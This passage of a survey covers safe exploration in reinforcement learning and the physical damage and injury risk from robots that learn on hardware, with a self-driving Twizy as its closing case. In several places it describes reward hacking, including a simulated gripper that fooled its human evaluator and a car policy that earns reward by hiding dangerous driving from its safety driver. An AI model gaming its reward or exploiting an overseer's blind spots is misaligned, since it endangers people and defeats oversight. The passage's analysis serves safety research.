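Someone learning to fly a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground and puts it down again, over and over, staying low enough to land safely by switching it off. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this habit into a rule for machines. The machine starts at a home state $s_0$ and explores under a policy $\pi_o$ until somebody recalls it at an unpredictable time $T$, perhaps because fuel is running low. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

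$$\Pr\left(\text{the machine gets from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0 \text{ under } \pi_r\right) \geq \delta$$

The probability covers both chance events and the machine's uncertainty about how its environment works. The machine represents that uncertainty as a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. It then picks the most informative exploration policy among those that are $\delta$-safe.

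Banning dangerous states is not enough to prevent irreversible outcomes. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in how many times they visit it. In another example, one of two routes is certain to lead back, but which one is uncertain, so the machine should not set out.

They prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their algorithm therefore imposes a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The resulting policies are still safe if the belief is sound, but they may explore less than $\delta$-safety allows.

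Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using real elevation data for a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter craters it could not leave. They measured exploration by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
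|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious version learned more than twice as much. But lowering the required chance of getting back from 98 to 70 percent increased the amount learned almost fivefold. A 98 percent requirement also allows a 2 percent chance of not getting back, which is twenty times the risk per episode in the calculation above.

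A later study, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), used a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars and found that a rover needs to check that each place is safe and that it can return from there. A rover that did not check for a way back quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With both checks, the rover explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach.

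The return condition limits the harm from reward hacking because it does not depend on the reward function. If the terrain model is right, a flawed reward could make the rover drive in circles but could not easily send it into a crater. However, the condition protects only against harm that the model's states can describe. If the model does not include windows, a robot could break one and still satisfy the condition by driving home.

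### Learners that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens to a learner that explores enough to be sure of finding the best behaviour. They consider learners that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that in any world a computer program could describe, the learner eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. This requirement is weaker than sublinear regret, because a learner in a trap can meet it.

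Their theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever. It concludes that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the learner. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is eventually either destroyed or unable to do anything that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable machine in the real world nearly always has some way of wrecking itself. The proof goes roughly like this:

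1. Suppose the learner tries some course of action a few times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the learner has seen so far, but in which one more try brings maximal reward forever.
3. A learner that is sure to become optimal in that world too cannot pass up the chance for good. It must therefore keep trying everything, without end.
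4. If some course of action destroys the learner with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

The last step is the 63 percent calculation with no limit on the number of episodes.

The theorem is a poor guide to what will happen to any particular robot. It does not predict when harm will occur, and it applies to learners that treat every computable world as possible, however strange. Engineers rule out nearly all of these worlds, most algorithms explore less as training goes on, and a robot with a frozen policy does not explore at all. The theorem matters more for machines that keep learning throughout their working lives, as Richard Sutton advocates, because their designers cannot have both guaranteed optimal behaviour everywhere and safety. This harm comes from exploration, so it occurs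 even if the learner's reward function is perfect.

Cohen and colleagues propose a learner called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to the mentor. They tested it in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 percent of steps and did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Its safety is not fully guaranteed, because it can still enter a trap when its estimate of the best action is wrong.

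### Asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose only objective is to avoid catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. The learner's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it aims to maximise the product of these chances. It never observes the payoffs and can only ask a mentor what to do. The paper assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, with the difference in risk at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

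Their first result is that if the learner asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero in the worst case, even when the mentor would have survived for certain. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the correct action in one doesn't help in the others. The learner never asks about most regions, so it guesses there and is often wrong, and the small risks compound until survival is almost impossible.

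The learner can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for standard algorithms to learn when mistakes do no lasting harm. It then follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. As the number of steps grows, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero.

Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in a task with traps and no resets. Kosoy had already shown that a learner could do this with an advisor who never enters traps, but only for a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved the result for infinitely many states. In that paper's setting, a car that crashes cannot make up for it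 however well it drives afterwards, and the measure of regret counts the crash in full.

The practical cost is high. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the number of questions in $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The Open Ant receives 24 numbers at each step. Ignoring constant factors, it would ask roughly 760,000 questions in a million steps, or about three for every four steps. According to the 2025 paper, the algorithm is not ready for practical use and needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

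This learner has no reward signal to hack because it learns only from the mentor. It can still cause harm if the mentor gives bad advice or if it misclassifies a new situation as familiar.

Yu and Heidt's 2026 algorithms find the best long-run policy in tasks with traps, without a mentor. However, they need to know in advance which states each action can lead to, and they may need data from several separate runs, because a run that has passed through a one-way door cannot go back to explore the side it left. Users can start new runs wherever they like in a simulator, but not with a single robot.

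### Is irreversibility only a matter of cost?

Few outcomes are strictly irreversible. Owners can replace damaged robots and floors, so a critic could say that "irreversible" just means "expensive". Theoretical work partly supports this view. Kosoy defines a measure of how bad a non-fatal error can be, and in the work of Leike and colleagues, whether an environment counts as recoverable depends on how far ahead the learner looks.

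An error that could be undone with enough time or money can still be permanent in practice. If recovery takes $k$ steps and the machine has $m$ steps of working life left, the error uses up a share $k/m$ of that life. A small share is a routine loss, but once $k$ reaches $m$, the machine never recovers. The price of replacing the machine matters in a similar way. If each episode carries a 0.1 percent risk of an accident, 1,000 episodes cause one accident on average. That accident ends the project if the robot is the only prototype, but not if it is a 500-dollar robot. Cohen and colleagues draw a similar line for children, whose parents try to arrange things so that they may break an arm but not a neck.

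Whether damage can be undone depends on whether someone is there to repair it. A robot alone on Mars cannot recover from a snapped leg, but the Open Ant's experimenters fixed one in less than ten minutes, so the break caused only a short delay.

Wear is harder to classify because a worn surface never returns exactly to its earlier state, so under a strict definition every step a robot takes is irreversible. A more useful test is whether the best achievable performance has fallen, and whether a new sheet of fibreboard would restore it. Wear also builds up without any single harmful action, so a safety check that looks for one large loss will miss an exploit that wears down the same spot slightly on each of ten thousand repetitions.

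A drone running low on battery can pass the point of recovery before anything breaks. Suppose it needs 6 percent of its charge to land. At 5 percent it is undamaged, still hovering and perhaps still earning reward, but no policy can save it. On the ground, a machine at 5 percent would only need recharging. A safeguard that waits for visible damage would act too late, which is why Moldovan and Abbeel's condition requires that, at every moment, the machine could still get home.

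The critic's argument is weakest when a person is injured. Injuries do vary in severity, and courts and insurers put prices on them, but compensation does not restore a severed spinal cord. Calling an injury an "acceptable cost" also leaves open who accepts it. A laboratory can accept a broken robot in exchange for faster learning, but it cannot accept an injury on a passer-by's behalf.

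## Damage to machines, objects and structures

Laboratories accept that some robots will break while learning, and some publish records of what broke. Most of the recorded damage came from ordinary learning, so it shows what damage learning can do to hardware even when the reward works as intended. Whether exploiting a flaw in the reward would do more damage depends on which parts it strains, how hard and for how long.

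### Why training ignores damage that the reward leaves out

*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, the 2017 study of high-torque robot arms, treats damage $d$ as a quantity separate from reward. Its aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping

$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid \pi] \le D_{\text{safe}}$$

where $D_{\text{safe}}$ is the amount of damage the operators will tolerate. Ordinary training has no such limit. Designers can instead put a price $\lambda$ on damage and train on $r - \lambda d$. If they leave damage out, $\lambda$ is zero, and a policy that earns 1 percent more reward but strips a gearbox every week ranks above one that spares the gearbox.

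A broken robot earns no further reward, so damage can reduce its total reward even when $\lambda$ is zero. This discourages damage only if it comes soon after its cause, because learners discount later rewards. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), one of the Open Ant's two algorithms, chose an action every 0.12 seconds and used a discount factor of 0.99. A reward 12 seconds away then counts for 37 percent of its value, one a minute away for less than 1 percent, and one half an hour away for about $10^{-65}$ of its value. A fall that stops the robot at once therefore affects what it learns, but a motor that overheats after half an hour does not. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in walking robots, whose motors warm up over periods orders of magnitude longer than those over which reinforcement learning can connect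 an action with its result.

Designers sometimes leave damage out of the reward because they cannot measure it. The Open Ant is modelled on the Gymnasium Ant, a standard simulated test task. The Gymnasium Ant's reward function subtracts points for large actions and, optionally, for large contact forces. A simulator computes those forces anyway, but Lupu and colleagues note that they are difficult to obtain on hardware. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also lists external forces among the signals that a physical robot can hardly measure by itself. Some kinds of damage are therefore harder to penalise on physical robots, which can actually be damaged, than in simulation.

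### Physical routes from exploit to damage

A moving machine has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so doubling its speed quadruples the energy that a collision has to absorb. Rewards for speed encourage hard impacts unless they also penalize landings and collisions. The simulated sensor fault in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* rewarded hard impacts directly, with a bonus that grew with the contact force. The damage from that fault is only projected, as is the joint damage to the simulated humanoid that rammed its arms against the ground.

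At Google DeepMind, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained policies in simulation for a soccer-playing humanoid 51 centimetres tall, with rewards for scoring and for moving forward quickly (*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). When they ran the policies on real robots, impacts from the fast gaits and kicks overloaded the knees and broke gears. The researchers then added a penalty for peaks in knee torque. Their final policy still walked almost three times as fast as the scripted controller they used for comparison.

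This is the clearest case here of a machine breaking because its reward left out damage. It counts as reward hacking if the intended objective included keeping the knees intact, which it presumably did. But the policies had learned in simulation, so the case is evidence of what a flawed reward can do to hardware, not of what happens when machines learn on hardware.

A motor that holds a joint still against a load draws current continuously but does no useful work. A reward for staying upright or holding a position encourages this if it doesn't penalize effort. In *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026), simulated walking robots occasionally settled into unrealistic postures that kept excessive torque on particular joints. The researchers suppressed these postures by adding a constraint based on a safety margin for each motor.

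**Heat.** In a simple electric motor, torque is proportional to current, and heat in the windings is proportional to the square of the current. A posture that needs twice the torque therefore heats the motor four times as fast. Ségas and colleagues report that long walks often end because a few joint motors overheat, well before the battery runs out. Many motors shut off before they burn out, but the robot may then fall over.

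According to *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), sustained overheating may damage hardware, but heavy temperature penalties tend to make policies overcautious even when the motors are cool.

**Fatigue and gear wear.** A load too small to break a part at once can still extend a crack slightly each time, and gear teeth lose material as they rub. Any reward that increases with movement and has no offsetting penalty encourages both kinds of damage. The soccer robots' performance degraded quickly, mainly because hip joints worked loose or position sensors lost their calibration, so they needed regular maintenance. Haarnoja and colleagues also altered the hips to spread the load and reduce fatigue breakages. An exploit that repeats one movement would concentrate wear on the same few teeth and joints.

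**Rapid switching.** Learned policies often flip between the largest commands available in each direction, which engineers call bang-bang control. Over one short step, the value of a command $a$ is often close to a straight line:

$$Q(s,a) \approx c + b\,a, \qquad -a_{\max} \le a \le a_{\max}$$

When reward is linear in the command $a$, with slope $b$, the best command is full power in one direction or the other, depending on the sign of $b$. Near a target, that sign can change at every step, and the command can reverse with it. If the designers subtract $k a^2$ for effort, the best command becomes the gentler $b/2k$, provided it lies within the limits. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) found that such bang-bang policies emerged in standard simulated control tasks, and that penalizing actions can hinder exploration.

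A policy that sends 40 commands a second and reverses direction with each one puts a joint through 72,000 full load cycles an hour, compared with 7,200 for a leg taking two steps a second.

Oscillating motor commands have overheated real drones. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) compared its smoother controllers with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose oscillations could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. In test flights, Neuroflight drew an average of 22.87 amperes, compared with 4.86 for the smoother controllers. It also followed the pilot's commands more closely, with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second against 9.28, so a reward for accuracy alone would have favoured it even though it used almost five times the current.

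Neuroflight's reward included a penalty for abrupt motor changes. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) reports that the reward had five components and produced smooth control in simulation, but that oscillations still appeared in real flight. The heating is well documented, but the mismatch between simulation and reality explains it better than reward hacking does.

### What broke on the Open Ant

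The Open Ant provides an unusually full record of wear during learning on hardware. Lupu and colleagues built two versions of the robot. The standard version has metal-geared motors, weighs 1.2 kilograms and costs about 2,200 dollars in parts. The Lite version has plastic-geared motors, weighs 0.98 kilograms and costs about 500 dollars. Both plug into a wall socket, so they can run for hours.

The robot walks inside a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres. When it crosses the edge, the rewarded direction switches to point towards the centre, so the experimenters do not have to carry it back. The reward for progress has no terms for torque, temperature or impacts.

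The standard version learned with both Sarsa and SAC, and the Lite version with SAC only. Each of the three combinations had five 80-minute trials, for a total of 20 hours. Sarsa's policies reached walking speeds of 2 to 4 centimetres per second. SAC's policies needed more interventions to free the legs from the cables, but they moved the robot more.

Only one leg broke during the trials, and the experimenters repaired it within ten minutes. It was missing a screw, which may have changed how it carried its load. The paper gives the algorithm that was running as Sarsa in one caption and SAC in another.

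More parts had failed during development:

- The feet wore through from repeated impacts, so the team printed flexible plastic "socks" for them.
- A hip cover fractured under the stress of walking, and the team redesigned it with a stronger joint.
- Leg housings cracked as stress built up. Surplus thread-locking glue and worn plastic gears in a motor were probably related to this.
- The outer shell cracked, and a leg shell failed after somebody overloaded it by hand.
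- A power plug seems to have lost contact briefly as the robot shook, which interrupted communication with the motors. Wiring the power directly to the board solved the problem.

The Lite version's motors were also too weak for continuous walking. The torque on a knee that is carrying weight is

$$\tau = \frac{mg}{n}\, L \sin\theta$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $n$ the number of feet on the ground, $L$ the distance from knee to foot, and $\theta$ the angle of the lower leg from the vertical. With two feet on the ground and the lower legs at 45 degrees, the Lite version needs

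$$\tau = \frac{0.98 \times 9.81}{2} \times 0.16 \times 0.707 \approx 0.54 \text{ Nm}$$

The Lite version's knee motor can produce up to 1.4 newton metres (Nm) of torque, but is rated for only 0.28 Nm of continuous torque. With all four feet on the ground, the load on each knee drops to 0.27 Nm, just within the rating, so the Lite can stand indefinitely at this angle. Walking on two legs at a time takes almost twice the torque that its motors can sustain. The standard version needs 0.66 Nm, and its motors are rated for 0.82 Nm.

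Lupu and colleagues tested the motors' limits by loading each robot heavily enough to stall its joints while the motors kept pushing for an hour. One of the Lite version's knee motors reached its limit of 72 degrees Celsius after about 30 minutes and shut down. The standard version's motors kept running, and heat sinks held them below their limit of 80 degrees.

The worn feet, cracked housings and broken leg came from ordinary use and development, and the shutdown came from a deliberate stress test, so none of them resulted from reward hacking. The robots in the trials earned reward by walking, which is what the designers wanted.

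The results show that a reward for progress does not account for wear. A gait that wore out the feet twice as fast over the same distance would have earned the same reward. The results also give a rough baseline for damage without reward hacking: one broken leg in 20 hours of learning. Lupu and colleagues did not take a comparable measurement of the same robot while it repeated an exploit, so the results cannot show whether an exploit does more damage.

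The Open Ant's actual reward gives nothing for crouching, but the Gymnasium Ant's reward includes points for staying upright. A robot trained on those points alone could earn them as easily in a low crouch as in a tall stance. By the torque formula, each of the Lite version's knees would carry 0.36 Nm in a crouch with all four feet down and the lower legs at 70 degrees from the vertical. That is about 30 percent above the rating, though the crouch would look harmless for many minutes.

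### Falls, repairs and interventions

Larger robots hit the ground with more force when they fall. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot directly on hardware, on an office floor and on outdoor cobblestones. The policy either set target angles for the joints or adjusted a built-in trotting rhythm. Six of the seven runs used the CrossQ algorithm, and the other used SAC for comparison.

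| Place and task | Method | Falls | Minutes, including evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, forward | SAC, joint angles | 43 | 40 |
| Office, forward | CrossQ, joint angles | 15 | 25 |
| Office, forward | CrossQ, trotting rhythm | 38 | 30 |
| Cobblestones, forward | CrossQ, joint angles | 19 | 19 |
| Cobblestones, forward | CrossQ, trotting rhythm | 39 | 17 |
| Cobblestones, any direction | CrossQ, joint angles | 6 | 25 |
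| Cobblestones, any direction | CrossQ, trotting rhythm | 43 | 33 |

There were 203 falls in 189 minutes, slightly more than one a minute. Each fall required someone to step in. Bohlinger and colleagues warn that falls can damage hardware, but report no breakages. The counts for the trotting rhythm are inflated because trotting regularly triggered the safety stops that protect the joints. The same method produced no falls during training in simulation.

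The reward affects how often a robot falls. In a simulated comparison, adding penalties to the basic reward for matching the target speed halved the number of falls. The run with the fewest falls was the least useful because the robot ended up just standing. Under the paper's formula, a motionless robot earns half of the maximum reward for matching a forward speed. This may have encouraged standing, though the paper presents the run as a failure to learn. In another run, the robot at first fell backward to avoid tipping forward, which resembles an exploit, but it stopped doing this as its balance improved with training.

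Some costs remain after learning stops. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, kept a ledger for a small robot arm that moved a cube into a tray and back again. In 51 minutes of robot time with frozen policies, it made 79 valid attempts, of which 58 succeeded. People intervened 11 times, often because the arm had knocked the cube out of reach, and a link in the wrist had to go back into its seat after the first two sessions. Telrandhe and Sharma point out that the software that decides what a robot should practise next usually treats every attempt as equally cheap. They propose maximising

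$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_n \left(G_n - \lambda^\top c_n\right)\right]$$

where $G_n$ is the improvement from attempt $n$, and $c_n$ lists its cost in time, joint movement and human interventions. Setting the weights $\lambda$ to zero makes all three free. Joint movement is only a stand-in for wear here, because the researchers have not yet compared it with motor current or temperature.

Published counts of damage probably understate how much an ordinary machine would suffer, because researchers choose or modify robots to survive learning. The Open Ant has oversized motors, and the soccer robots had printed bumpers and played on rubber tiles. Hu and colleagues chose a 3.4-kilogram humanoid partly because it could run for over an hour without overheating. They hung it by elastic ropes from a robot arm, which lifted it after a failure.

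### Objects and surroundings

Learning robots have also destroyed the things they handle. Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, spent two years training 22 robot arms to insert plugs, keys and sockets into tight openings. They compared standard reinforcement learning at several levels of built-in knowledge about the robot and the task. At the most destructive level they tested in full, the policy commanded forces directly, over a range scaled to the task. It damaged or destroyed 26 objects with the SAC algorithm and 31 with PPO. With three runs of 500 attempts for each of the 22 tasks, that is roughly one object per thousand attempts. The next level up exceeded the project's safety threshold, so they did not run it on all the tasks.

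Scaling the forces also raised the average success rate from 7.5 to 27 percent, so better performance came with more damage. Voigt and Haddadin attribute the damage to violent contact during failed insertions. It is therefore evidence about learning with too much force and too little knowledge of the task, not about reward hacking. A more structured method also learned on the real arms, but it built in the stages of an insertion and kept the arm compliant. It succeeded at all 22 tasks, each within an hour, and caused no damage beyond normal wear.

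The risk of damage can lead developers to abandon training on real hardware. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes an attempt to train a real soldering robot with reinforcement learning. Exploration could easily damage the tip of the iron, people had to intervene often, and the policies frequently settled on poor solutions, so the developers adopted another method.

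Test rigs are at risk when the reward depends on the force that a robot applies to them. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the humanoid learned to swing from the supporting arm, and the reward depended on the strength $A$ of its rhythmic pull:

$$r = e^{-0.005\,(A - A_{\text{target}})^2}$$

The target was about 18 newtons. Pulling twice as hard would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.2, so the robot had no incentive to strain the rig. If the reward had risen with $A$ instead, the best policy would have been to pull as hard as possible, which could have damaged the rig. The shape of a reward function can therefore limit a load even when the function has no term for damage.

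For walls, doors and shelving, the estimates here are projections too. Suppose the delivery robot that spins its wheels against a wall weighs 20 kilograms, and its tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.6, the value that Lupu and colleagues measured for the Open Ant's floor. It then pushes with a force of

$$0.6 \times 20 \times 9.81 \approx 118 \text{ N}$$

which is about the weight of 12 kilograms. A brick wall would not be affected, but a cupboard door might give way. In an hour, the tyres would also slide 3.6 kilometres over the same patch of floor and turn about 420 kilojoules into heat.

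A small push can cause a large accident if it brings down a loaded shelf. At one metre per second, the delivery robot has only 10 joules of kinetic energy. A shelf holding 200 kilograms of stock at a height of 1.5 metres stores about 2,900 joules, nearly 300 times as much, and it may withstand hundreds of nudges before a bracket fails. A machine with too little energy to break things itself can therefore still cause damage by releasing energy already stored in its surroundings.

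## Risk to people, with cars as the main case

If the delivery robot pushes over a loaded shelf, its owners lose some stock, and anyone standing in the aisle could be killed. Whether an exploit injures anyone depends on how much energy reaches a person, how often people come within range, and how much time there is to intervene.

Suppose a machine passes $N$ people a day and endangers a share $p$ of them, and a human guard steps in soon enough in a share $q$ of those cases. The expected number of dangerous cases per day that nobody stops is

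$$N\,p\,(1-q)$$

In an invented example, a car passes 500 people a day and endangers one in a thousand, and its guard catches 95 percent of these cases. The guard then misses about one case every 40 days. With a hundred cars running the same policy, equally good guards would miss 2.5 cases a day. Reward hacking would raise these numbers. If a dangerous behaviour earns high reward, training makes the cars endanger people more often, but the guards get no better.

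### The energy of a car

A very light car weighs about 500 kilograms. At 10 and 30 kilometres per hour, its kinetic energy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 500 \times 2.78^2 \approx 1.9 \text{ kJ} \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \times 500 \times 8.33^2 \approx 17 \text{ kJ}$$

The delivery robot, by comparison, has 10 joules at one metre per second.

A person who can be pushed away does not take the full amount. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, model a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The energy that compresses the spring is

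$$\Delta K = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}\, v^2$$

where $m_R$ is the mass of the machine, $m_H$ the mass of the part of the body that it sets moving, and $v$ the speed at which they meet. For a standing adult of 75 kilograms, the 500-kilogram car delivers about 250 joules at 10 km/h and 2.3 kilojoules at 30 km/h.

Someone with their back to a wall cannot move away when the car hits them, which has the same effect as making $m_H$ infinite. At 10 km/h, the impact then involves the car's full 1.9 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much energy as in an impact with a free-standing person at about 28 km/h. The person absorbs less than these figures because part of the energy bends the car. Still, an exploit that brings a car close to walls and gates could be dangerous even at walking pace.

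### Contact limits for robots

Robots that work beside people have to stay far below these energies. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and current 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition puts a robot in Class I if its arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Robots that exceed any of these limits belong to Class II and need more reliable safety functions. The class depends on the most the hardware can do without safety software restraining it, so learning cannot make a Class I robot stronger or faster than its class allows.

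Most industrial robots belong to Class II. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, their installations need a safety function that can limit the robot's speed to 250 millimetres per second or less.

Where robots and people work without a fence, the standard also limits the force and pressure of any contact. These limits come from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a University of Mainz project that measured when pressure became painful at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. If contact lasts less than half a second and the body can move away, the force limit is at least twice the limit for a trapped body part. For a finger, the gripper manufacturer Robotiq gives a limit of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. The specification allowed no impacts to the head or neck, according to slides by the German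 research institute Fraunhofer IFF.

Pain normally begins at lower loads than even mild injury, so exceeding a limit does not necessarily injure someone. But the limits are based on few experiments, and a sharp tool concentrates the same force on a smaller area.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, Zanella and colleagues set the energy of the collision equal to the energy that the tissue can store at the permitted force:

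$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}\, v_{\max}^2 = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness of the tissue. Suppose the delivery robot hits a hand with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. If the hand can move away, the force limit is 280 newtons and the robot may travel at up to 1.3 metres per second. If the robot traps the hand against a wall, the force limit is 140 newtons and the maximum speed is 0.11 metres per second.

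A trapped hand may store only 0.13 joules. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft standard on contact with moving machines, has a similar limit of 0.18 joules per square centimetre for its mildest group of impacts. The 500-kilogram car at 10 km/h carries about 15,000 times as much energy as the trapped hand may store, so a car can protect people only by not hitting them. ISO 10218 does not apply to machines that transport people or to service robots that interact with the public, so its limits are only a useful comparison for cars and many delivery robots.

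### Why learning undermines a risk assessment

The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that safety depends on the whole application, so the risk assessment has to consider the robot together with its task, tools and surroundings. Such an assessment works well for a frozen policy, but if the policy keeps changing, the robot may later do something nobody assessed.

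Suppose an assessor watches the delivery robot drive down the middle of a corridor. Any hand it bumps can move away, so the assessor approves a speed of 1.3 metres per second. Some months later, the robot has learned to press itself against the wall with its wheels spinning. Only its behaviour has changed, but it can now trap a hand, so the permitted speed is less than a tenth of what the assessor approved. The danger comes from the speed at which it reaches the wall, since its push once there is about 118 newtons, within the 140-newton limit.

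An assessor could instead assume that every contact might trap somebody. Zanella and colleagues recommend this where trapping is possible, and show that it also keeps the force within limits in milder collisions. But the robot would have to slow from its usual average of 0.4 metres per second to 0.11, so its deliveries would take nearly four times as long. Limits that the policy cannot change also help, because they leave the assessor fewer possible behaviours to consider.

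### *Learning to Drive in a Day*

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes what it calls the first real car driven by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network as the policy. An experiment published in 2007 had already used reinforcement learning to make a car follow a GPS track in an area without obstacles. Kendall and colleagues instead trained their car to follow a lane using a camera image.

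The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seater electric vehicle that weighs 500 kilograms and can reach 80 km/h. The policy trained on 250 metres of private road. It received images from one roof camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a steering angle and a target speed.

Kendall and colleagues first used a driving simulator to choose settings such as the learning rate. There they found that ending an episode early, before the car had gone far wrong, led to better policies. On the real road, the policy started again from random values, and training repeated four steps:

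1. The safety driver started an episode, and the car drove with some random variation added to its steering and speed.
2. The reward was the car's forward speed, so the total reward for an episode roughly measured the distance it covered.
3. The episode ended when the safety driver took over with the brake, throttle, steering wheel or emergency stop, or when the car exceeded 10 km/h.
4. The driver returned the car to the centre of the lane, which took about 10 seconds, while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy.

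One version of the policy learned directly from the camera images. Another first used a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in a 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
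| Learned from full images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

The best policy drove the whole route after covering less than the length of the road in training. The speed cut-off also limited the car's kinetic energy to about 1.9 kilojoules. The random variation had to suit the safety driver as well as the algorithm, because wider variation lets the algorithm explore more but is harder for a person to anticipate.

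Kendall and colleagues report no collisions and no exploits. This is weak evidence that such a reward is safe, since training lasted at most 37 minutes and the car only had to follow one lane. They warn that a car trained this way might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. They suggest that future rewards could depend on the car's instructions, so that a car told to turn right would earn its reward only if it did.

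### What the "undo" command restored

Some episodes ended for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, often because another driver wanted to use the road. The safety driver could then give an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the model to its earlier state. This prevented the car from learning from interruptions it did not cause.

The "undo" command restored the model to an earlier state but could not reverse events on the road. If the Twizy had hit the other vehicle, the command would have erased the learner's only example of a collision to avoid, and the damage would have remained.

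The command also made the safety driver's judgement part of the reward function. If the driver undoes an episode in which the car was partly at fault, the policy misses a penalty it should have received. Somebody can think about each of 11 episodes, but over thousands, hasty use of "undo" could remove one kind of mistake from training almost completely.

### What a reward based on takeovers could teach

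If a car is rewarded for how far it drives before the safety driver takes over, dangerous driving that the driver doesn't notice earns as much reward as good driving.

Compare two invented policies. The first makes one obvious mistake per kilometre, such as drifting over the centre line, and the safety driver catches every one. The second makes two mistakes per kilometre by passing too close to cyclists on the side that the driver sees poorly, and the driver catches one in five. Their average distances between takeovers are

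$$\frac{1{,}000}{1 \times 1} = 1{,}000 \text{ m} \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}000}{2 \times 0.2} = 2{,}500 \text{ m}$$

The second policy earns 2.5 times as much reward per episode but makes twice as many dangerous mistakes. It also leaves 1.6 mistakes per kilometre uncorrected, while the first leaves none. The simulated gripper that only appeared to hold an object exploited the same weakness, a human evaluator's poor view.

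This type of reward also gives a crash the same score as a precaution. An episode that ends after 100 metres earns 100 metres of reward, whether the driver braked gently because a child was near the kerb or the car hit the child. Both outcomes score higher than staying parked, which earns nothing. Designers could subtract a large penalty for collisions, but the car would learn nothing from it until its first collision.

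Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 per step. At ten decisions a second, a reward three seconds away counts for about 4 percent of its value. Training would then give the car little incentive to slow down for a blind bend if the likely takeover was still several seconds ahead.

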